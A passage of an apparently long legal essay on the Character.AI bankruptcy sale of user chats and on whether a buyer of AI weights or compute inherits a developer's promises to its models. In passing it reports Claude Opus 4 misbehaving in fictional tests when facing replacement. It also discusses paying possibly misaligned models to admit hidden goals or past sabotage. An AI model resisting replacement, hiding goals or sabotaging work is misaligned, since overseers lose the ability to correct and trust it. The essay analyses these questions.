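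The signed agreement, dated November 16, is Docket No. 179 in the case, and *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how it deals with users. The company's statements to the buyer about privacy consents, age checks, minors and state attorneys general expire at the closing. In an ordinary sale, a buyer worried about old chats would want those statements to survive, backed by an indemnity or money in escrow, but this buyer relies mainly on the judge for protection.

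The agreement requires a court order that lets chats and account data move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The order must also find that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the closing, and it must not impose obligations the buyer has not accepted. This last condition limits what objectors can win, because if the judge adds a privacy duty that the buyer rejects, the buyer can presumably walk away, leaving the company with its backup bidder, Immersive Holdings. But the judge can refuse to approve the sale until the buyer accepts the duty, and the buyer would then have expressly assumed it.

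The final terms may differ from the November agreement. The winning bid includes more than $7.3 million of non-cash consideration, which the company has not itemised and which may include assumed liabilities. To find out whether a particular liability transferred, a reader would need the signed agreement, any later amendment and the final order.

### Lawsuits over harm to users

Character.AI settled several of the families' lawsuits earlier in 2026, and the Garcia case ended in October. Any settlement money the company had not paid by October 12 is a claim in the bankruptcy. People who have not settled have the same kind of claim, but they must also prove it.

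The two winning bids include $44.7 million in cash. Disney had already paid $7.5 million by mid-October, and if that payment counts toward its $20 million, the new cash is $37.2 million. Bankruptcy costs come out of this cash before unsecured creditors receive anything.

Kentucky sued the company and its founders in January 2026. Bankruptcy does not normally stop a state from suing to enforce its consumer protection laws, though the state cannot collect a money judgment from the company outside the bankruptcy. The order the agreement calls for would protect the buyer, so it should not affect claims against the founders.

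The closing date will matter as it did for the pump. Suppose a user talks to a character for a year before the closing and for three months afterwards, and is then hospitalized. The buyer has a defense only for the chats before the closing, so the two sides would argue over which chats caused the harm.

| Claim | Against Character Technologies | Against the buyer, if the judge signs the order the agreement requires |
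|---|---|---|
| Injury from chats before the closing | Yes, for a share of the sale proceeds | No, unless the claimant lacked proper notice |
| Injury from chats after the closing | No | Yes, as the operator |
| Default under one of the contracts taken over | Usually only until the default is cured | Yes, for the cure cost and later performance |
| Breach of the company's privacy promise | Yes, but a money loss is hard to prove | Only if the buyer accepted the promise |

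### What the states asked for and how the company replied

On October 14, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court what they would want from any buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists the conditions:

- age checks that do not rely only on a declared birthdate
- limits on open-ended chats with minors
- removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers
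- safeguards for users in crisis
- a privacy program
- advertising opt-outs that work across devices
- no training on chats beyond what users and parents validly agreed to
- a chance for every user to delete their data before a sale
- an end to misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human

According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, the company's standard sale contract, filed on November 5, contained none of these nine conditions. It also provided that investigations by attorneys general would not count as a material adverse effect, a serious problem that can let a buyer withdraw. The buyer who signed on November 16 made no commitment about privacy or safety after the closing.

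The states, by then 41 and the District of Columbia, objected on November 20. They argued that state law bars the sale of users' personal information, especially chats that are sensitive or that users wrote as minors, and the transfer of the platform without the safeguards it requires. They wanted the court to reject the lead bidder and, at minimum, to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data (Hong 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

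The company replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that this is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said that user information moves with the platform so that people can keep their accounts and chat histories, and that no under-18 accounts or associated data would transfer.

That exclusion is a real concession, because the states had counted more than 2.1 million minors' accounts among those for sale. But it works only if the company knows which users are minors. In October the states argued that Character.AI had lacked adequate age checks from 2022 through 2025, so it had probably recorded many minors as adults.

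The company also described the buyer as "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the platform. This is poor evidence that the buyer assumed any obligation, because the seller made the statement, it identifies no specific duty, and the November agreement contained no such commitment. A privacy policy published by the buyer would protect users better, since a company that breaks its own published policy can face consumer protection claims whatever the sale order provides.

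The states could get more from a sentence in the order such as "The buyer will delete a user's chats within 30 days of a request, and any attorney general may enforce this paragraph." The enforcement clause is important because a buyer can promise something for people's benefit without giving them a right to sue, as the Massachusetts hospital executives found.

### The promise not to sell personal information

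Character.AI told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration," according to *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). The states consider the auction a breach of that promise.

Under the Bankruptcy Code, if a company's policy prohibits transferring personal information to outsiders, a sale of that information must either be consistent with the policy or get the court's specific approval. Before approving the sale, the court must hear from a consumer privacy ombudsman, and it cannot approve the sale if someone shows it would violate other law. The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases in the region appointed an ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, on November 18. But Bot Mutiny argues the rule does not apply because Character.AI's policy allowed transfers.

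The states' reading is closer to what a user would probably have understood, but the company's is closer to how the law often treats a business sale. Under California's main privacy statute, for example, a business that passes to a new owner, in bankruptcy or otherwise, is generally not considered to have sold its users' personal information if the new owner uses that information consistently with the statute. A company that wants its promise to survive a sale should therefore write: "We will not transfer your chats to a new owner unless it agrees in writing to follow this policy."

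If the sale breaks the promise, users will have a claim against a shell company that no longer controls the platform. The new owner would have no obligation to honour requests to delete data, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). That fairly describes the November agreement, but some state privacy laws give residents a right to deletion that applies directly to large businesses. The matching duty to delete binds the new owner because of what it does with the data, so nobody has to prove that it assumed the seller's liabilities.

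### What the models learned from the chats

Excluding a minor's account from the sale does not remove what the models learned from it. The company discloses that it trains its models on users' interactions. Jones points out that models can retain personal information, which people can sometimes recover, and wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models. The company has told the buyer that it kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied, so the court could ask for those records.

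The states asked the court to exclude from the sale both the sensitive data and any models trained on it. They relied on cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy models. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy models built with personal information from children under 13 who had used its Kurbo program. The photo app company Everalbum had to destroy models built from users' biometric data. Both orders applied to the company that had misused the data. It would be harder to make a later buyer destroy a model it bought under a free-and-clear order, so the states have good reason to raise this before the closing.

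Excluding those models could remove much of what the buyer is paying for, and the families would then share a smaller sum. The court may prefer a narrower remedy, such as requiring the buyer to retrain the models without the disputed data by a set date.

The promises in dispute were all made to people. State attorneys general and an ombudsman can speak for the users, who could also file their own objections. No reported filing concerns a commitment to a model, and the agreement treats the models and weights purely as property. The judge's decision on December 7 and 8 is therefore unlikely to settle whether a promise to a model is a liability that a buyer could assume or that a court could free the buyer from.

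## Buying weights or compute from a company that made promises to its models

If a developer that has made promises to its models sells its weights or chips, the buyer will want to know which of those promises bind it. No court appears to have decided such a case, so the answer has to come from the ordinary rules on assumption.

### What developers have promised and researchers have proposed

The most specific public pledge is in Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any models it put to significant internal use from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company." The same wording was still on its website in October 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called the measures "steps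 beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs."

Anthropic gave practical as well as moral reasons for its promises. Users and researchers value old models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 misbehaved when it faced replacement and had no ethical way to argue against it. Models might also have preferences or experiences that matter morally. When Anthropic retires a model, it interviews the model and records its preferences, but it does not promise to act on them.

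A buyer would have to compare several documents, because the wording varies. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes the character the company wants its models to have, includes a pledge to preserve model weights, with an exception for extreme cases such as a legal duty to delete them. In the same document, the company also says it will try to preserve them "even if Anthropic ceases to exist." Anthropic's *Model deprecations* has a shorter version for paying customers, which mentions "long-term preservation of model weights." In late November 2026, it listed six recently retired models.

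A developer can also do more for a model than it has promised. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users and gave it a newsletter for its essays. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company declines to commit to doing the same for every model. A buyer who assumed only the company's commitments would therefore have a good argument for closing the newsletter.

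Researchers have also proposed paying models that may be hiding goals their developer did not intend, a problem called misalignment. The developer could offer money for an admission, for evidence of past sabotage, or for honest work on making later models safe. The money would go to causes the model chooses. In some versions it stays invested for years, until better tools exist for checking whether the model kept its side of the deal. That check may need the model's weights and the records of its work, so a developer that loses them can make the deal impossible to settle even if the money is intact.

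### Who could enforce a promise to a model

An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot own money, sign a contract or sue. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a range of proposed solutions. At one end, the model itself would be a party to the contract, which would take a change in the law or an unusually bold judge. In the middle is a trust or foundation whose charter requires it to represent the model. At the other end, the developer contracts with trusted individuals, who promise to use the money as agreed. Nardo expects most of the credibility to come from the character of those people and little from legal mechanisms.

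If the developer owes its duty to a foundation or named individuals, they can sue. In an asset sale they are ordinary creditors, and the buyer can assume or refuse the obligation like any other.

A trust usually needs a beneficiary who can take the trustee to court. Charitable trusts are an exception because a state attorney general can enforce them. The Uniform Trust Code, which most states have adopted in some form, also allows trusts for a non-charitable purpose, such as maintaining a grave. A person named in the trust document can enforce one of these, but for no more than 21 years under the Code's standard text. A trust to preserve weights could therefore end sooner than its drafter expected, although some states allow longer terms. A foundation set up as a nonprofit corporation avoids this problem because it is a legal person.

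The foundation should also give the developer something in return, since courts do not normally enforce a bare promise of a gift. The model's own work may not count, because the developer already controls the model and could argue that it was already entitled to that work. The contract can instead give the foundation real duties, such as keeping the records of the deal and reporting on how it spends the money. Courts in some states will enforce a pledge to a charity even if the charity gives nothing in return, but a drafter should not depend on this.

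A public statement is a much weaker basis for a claim. Anthropic's pledge names no other party and requires nothing in exchange. Anthropic wrote that it did not intend its constitution as "some kind of rigid legal document", and it describes the current version as an account of its intentions. A user or researcher who had relied on the pledge could ask a court to enforce it, but would struggle to show a loss, because the company promised only to keep the weights, not to let anyone use them. A regulator might do better by arguing that a broken promise had deceived customers, and the page addressed to paying customers would support that argument better than the constitution.

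Developers make other promises of this kind. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* covers a plan for independent audits and internal controls that six companies, including OpenAI and Google, signed in September 2026. The phrase "morally binding" suggests that a court could do little to enforce the plan.

A buyer should be careful about assuming a pledge that was not legally binding. If the list of assumed liabilities includes "the seller's published commitment to preserve model weights", the buyer has contractually promised the seller to keep that commitment.

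The time limit can also cause trouble. Suppose a developer promises to keep a model's weights for as long as the company exists, sells them, and dissolves a month later. A buyer that assumed the promise word for word could then delete the weights, because the period has ended. The list should replace the seller's lifetime with a fixed term, such as 30 years from the closing. It should also carry over any exception for legally required deletion, or the buyer could face a court order that conflicts with its contract.

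### An invented sale of weights and compute

In this invented example, a developer with 50,000 chips signs a contract with a foundation whose trustees represent one of its models. The model has pointed out sabotage in its own earlier work, and in return the developer promises to keep the model's weights, to pay the foundation $10 million in five equal yearly instalments for causes the model chose, and to reserve 1% of its compute for running the model later. Before the first instalment falls due, the developer gets into difficulty and sells all its weights and 49,900 of its chips.

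The foundation has a signed contract, so each promise is a liability under almost any definition. If the developer had only announced the promises on its website, the result could depend on whether the definition included the word "commitment".

| Promise | Buyer assumes only scheduled items, and the schedule omits all three | Buyer assumes all liabilities relating to the assets | Agreement does not mention liabilities |
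|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights | Seller | Buyer | Seller |
| Pay $10 million | Seller | Disputed, probably the buyer | Seller |
| Reserve 1% of compute | Seller, which has too few chips | Buyer, but the number of chips is unclear | Seller, which has too few chips |

Under the scheduled-items clause, the foundation has a claim only against a shell company. If unsecured creditors get 25 cents on the dollar, as in one of the earlier examples, the $10 million promise is worth $2.5 million. The other two promises are worth less, because the foundation would have to put a dollar amount on its loss, and it is hard to value the loss from somebody deleting a file the foundation never owned. A court might award a token sum. The contract could set an amount in advance, but a court will enforce it only if it is a reasonable estimate and not a penalty.

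The broad clause most easily transfers the promises about weights and compute, since each concerns an asset on the buyer's list. Whether it transfers the $10 million debt is less clear. The buyer would argue that the debt is fixed, covers work done before the closing, and doesn't depend on whether anyone runs the model again. That argument would carry weight under the clause in the ITG case, where the liability had to arise from the buyer's use of the brands. But the broad clause's "relating to" is wider. An unpaid bill for repairing a machine relates to the machine, and the model's disclosures let the developer repair its software and later models, which the buyer now owns. The seller therefore has a slightly better argument. In a bankruptcy sale, the buyer would probably win because the Third Circuit demanded clear language in the Weinstein case.

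If the agreement doesn't mention the three promises, the general rule leaves them all with the seller. But if the list of assets includes "all contracts of the business", the foundation can argue that the buyer, by accepting those contracts, took over the foundation's contract and so promised to perform it. The buyer can answer that a contract consisting almost entirely of the seller's duties is hardly an asset. Naming the foundation's contract in the excluded list should avoid this dispute.

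A buyer might also schedule the contract but assume only liabilities "arising after the closing". All five instalments fall due after the closing, but the model did the work before it. The foundation would then have the same argument as the owner of the flooded food plant, with $10 million at stake.

### A file can be copied and a chip cannot

A seller that promised to preserve a model's weights can sell them and still keep its promise if the buyer lets it retain a copy. Buyers normally acquire every copy and require the seller to destroy any that remain, since a rival who obtained the file would have most of what the buyer paid for. The agreement therefore has to list the retained copy among the excluded assets. Suitable wording would be: "One encrypted copy of the model's weights, with the software needed to load them, which a custodian will hold for preservation only." The clause includes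 the software because the weights may be unusable without it.

Storage itself costs very little. If the file is two terabytes and storage costs $25 per terabyte a month, three copies in different places cost $1,800 a year. A fund of $60,000 earning 3% would pay for that indefinitely. The custodian would charge much more to guard a valuable model against theft, and the buyer would reasonably want a say in choosing the custodian. A seller that is about to dissolve can't keep paying the fee, so the parties could deduct it from the price at closing and pay it to the foundation.

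Retaining a copy also helps a seller that has other reasons to avoid a breach, for example because its directors signed the original promise. Alternatively, the buyer can agree to preserve the file. If the seller promised to "preserve" the weights, it is enough that they exist somewhere safe, but a promise to "keep" them may require the seller to hold them itself.

None of this works for compute, because the seller has 100 chips left and cannot run the model on chips it has sold. It might even claim that it has kept its promise, because 1% of its compute is now one chip. The foundation would reply that the seller reserved 500 chips when it signed.

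The percentage is just as awkward for a buyer. Suppose the buyer assumes the reservation and already owns a million chips. One percent of "its compute" could mean 10,000 chips, or roughly 500 if the promise covers only the chips it bought from the developer. At $2 per chip-hour, 500 chips cost about $8.8 million a year, so a reservation with no end date could easily cost more than the $10 million debt. The original contract should state a quantity and a deadline, for example one million chip-hours at any time before 2040, which would cost about $2 million at the same rate. The foundation would also have a definite sum to claim if the developer failed to supply the hours.

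### If the buyer acts as though the promises were its own

If the sale used the scheduled-items clause, the buyer declined to assume any of the three promises. Its conduct after the closing could still give the foundation a claim, but the foundation would need separate evidence for each promise.

The buyer first announces, "We will honour the company's commitments to its models." This is better evidence of assumption than most public statements, because the buyer is speaking about itself and mentions commitments. But readers would take it to mean the published pledges. If the foundation's contract was private, the buyer can say it was thinking of the weights, not an undisclosed $10 million debt. The date also matters. If the announcement led the foundation to drop plans to ask a court to stop the sale, the foundation has relied on it. When it drops those plans, it should write to the buyer,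 say what it is giving up, and ask for confirmation that the announcement covers its contract.

The buyer then keeps storing the weights. On its own, this is about as ambiguous as Betz's request for more time, since owners generally keep what they have just bought. It becomes stronger evidence if the model is retired and earns nothing, or if the buyer follows terms found only in the foundation's contract. If that contract requires a yearly certificate that the file is intact, and the buyer sends one, that is difficult to explain except as performance. Even then, it is evidence only about the weights, not the instalments.

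Finally, the buyer pays the foundation $2 million. In the cases where creditors won, the buyers had made regular payments for about a year. A single payment may show only that the buyer wanted to avoid bad publicity in its first month. The foundation's case is much stronger if the covering letter calls the payment "the first of five", or if the buyer's accounts show the other $8 million as a debt. A buyer that wants to pay only once needs the same kind of countersigned letter as the buyer paying the castings supplier.

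The three acts support one another. The announcement might have meant that the buyer was taking on only the weights, but it seems broader once the buyer has paid an instalment. In Texas, though, the foundation would need an express assumption, and only the announcement comes close to being one.

A buyer's lawyers could also easily miss what its engineers say to the model. To get more disclosures, the engineers might tell the model that the old deal still stands. The buyer would then be benefiting from the foundation's contract while knowing its terms, which in Massachusetts is enough for a claim unless the buyer rebuts it. The model could not sue over these messages, but the foundation could ask for the logs. The legal team should therefore tell the engineers whether the company has assumed the deal before anyone mentions it to the model.

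A buyer may have reasons other than liability to honour the promises. Anthropic writes that its constitution directly shapes how Claude behaves, and the January 2026 text contained the pledge about weights. A developer that trains a model on such a document sells a model whose behaviour the promise may have influenced, even if the duty to keep the promise stays with the developer. Nobody knows how much a broken promise would change what such a model does, but keeping the weights takes only a few terabytes of storage, so a buyer paying hundreds of millions of dollars might prefer to keep the promise rather than take the risk.

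### What a promisor can arrange before any sale

The developer can protect its promises while it is still solvent and wants the model and the foundation to believe them. Each safeguard has drawbacks, and a later board or owner may find a way around it.

The contract with the foundation can forbid the developer to sell the weights, or more than a stated share of its compute, unless the buyer signs an agreement to assume the promises. This costs nothing until there is a sale, when the buyer will deduct the $10 million from its price and some bidders may leave. The clause doesn't bind a buyer who never signed it, so the foundation needs advance notice of any sale, perhaps 30 days, to ask a court to stop it. After the closing, the foundation has a claim against the shell. It may also have one against a buyer that knew of the restriction and persuaded the developer to break it.

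A bankruptcy court could still approve a free-and-clear sale to a buyer who refused to assume the promises. Outside bankruptcy, a buyer can avoid the clause by buying the developer's shares, since the company itself then sells nothing. The company remains bound by its promises, but the new owner decides how much money the company has left to perform them.

**The sale agreement should name the foundation as a beneficiary.** A general clause denying rights to outsiders may defeat the foundation's claim even if the buyer has assumed its contract. The agreement should say: "The foundation may enforce this section directly, and the parties may not change it without the foundation's written consent." This places almost no burden on the seller, and the buyer's only added risk is that the foundation will enforce the obligations the buyer agreed to. However, the people negotiating the sale write this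 clause, and they may not be those who made the promise, so it is reliable only if the earlier contract obliges the developer to include it.

The developer can **fund the promise at the start** by paying into an independent trust when it makes the deal. About $8.9 million earning 4% would cover five yearly payments of $2 million. A developer that expects to earn 15% on its own business would value those payments at about $6.7 million, so paying early costs it about $2.2 million. The developer can also give a custodian a copy of the weights at the same time and buy chip-hours from a cloud provider in advance, though the provider might fail and old chips will lose value.

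A later sale then has little effect on the $10 million, because the seller no longer owes it. This is the strongest of the four protections, but creditors may be able to recover the money if the developer was already insolvent when it paid. If the developer kept a right to take the money back, that right could also pass to whoever buys its assets. Such a right is hard to avoid, since the developer will want a refund if the model's disclosures turn out to be false. The trust document should therefore have an independent person decide whether they were false, and should direct any forfeited money to a named charity.

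In the comments on Nardo's proposal, a reader called eggsyntax suggests a similar arrangement in which an escrow agent holds the money and the trusted individuals only judge whether the model has met the conditions, so they have no chance to keep the money themselves. However, a developer that must pay up front may decide not to make the offer.

The developer can give the foundation a security interest, a type of lien, in the weights or some of the chips. The foundation files a public notice, and the lien generally follows the assets to a buyer unless the foundation releases it. In a free-and-clear sale, the lien moves to the proceeds. If it ranks first, the foundation gets its full $10 million instead of $2.5 million, which leaves less for the other creditors.

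Lenders will dislike this, because those who finance chips usually want the first lien on them, and existing loan agreements may forbid any other. A lien on the weights raises a different problem, since a lender's usual remedy is to seize the property. Few governments or buyers would let a foundation that represents a possibly misaligned model take possession of that model's weights. The contract can have a neutral custodian hold the file and limit the foundation to payment from a sale. The lien is then good security for the $10 million but much less useful for enforcing the promise to preserve the weights.

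All four measures depend on who controls the foundation. If the developer appoints the trustees, a company that buys the developer's shares can replace them with people who will release the lien, amend the contract and accept a token payment. The developer should give up the power to appoint trustees when it signs. Lawyers might also ask for rules that let trustees release a promise only for full value and require notice to an outside party, such as a state attorney general.

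Some people would want a later board to be able to undo these promises. In the same comments, Stephen Fowler objects that it isn't in humanity's interest for prominent researchers to feel obliged to a non-human entity, and that such deals give an intelligent system another way to manipulate society. His objection is strongest against a lien or a claim on compute, which would give a model's representatives some power over a working AI business, and weak against a stored file or a fixed donation to causes that the trustees have checked for harm. A drafter can address part of the objection with an exception for safety or legal orders, if someone other than the company that would save money by using the exception decides when it applies.

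### Short deals and long promises

Some researchers would avoid most of these difficulties by making deals that both sides can complete right away. For example, a model might show its developer a flaw it had hidden, and the developer would pay a charity the day staff confirmed the flaw, within the same week. Someone who bought the company's assets a year later would have no debt from that deal to assume or refuse. Nardo favours small early payments, such as $100 to a charity at a model's request, partly to establish that developers pay what they promise.

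That works for things people can check quickly. But a developer may also want to buy good behaviour over several years, such as the absence of sabotage in a long research project, which nobody can confirm right away. Large early payments are risky too. Raemon, another commenter, argues that people should pay only once they can reliably detect AI systems doing catastrophic things, which could be a long time away. A developer might be sold more than once in that time. Its promises therefore need long-term credibility, which depends partly on what happened to earlier promises. Later models may learn from their training data whether a sale left an earlier model's foundation with a claim against a company that had no assets.

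Mikhail Samin points out that the developer controls what the model sees, so the model cannot easily tell whether the contract, the trust or the lien exists. No sale agreement can solve this problem, and a public filing helps outsiders more than it helps the model.

A developer can combine the two approaches for money, though not for compute. It pays the trust on the day of the deal, and the trustees wait as long as they need to before spending anything. The model's causes may wait ten years for the money, but the payment no longer depends on the developer's solvency or on who owns it. The remaining risk is that the trustees misuse the money or judge the model's conduct badly.
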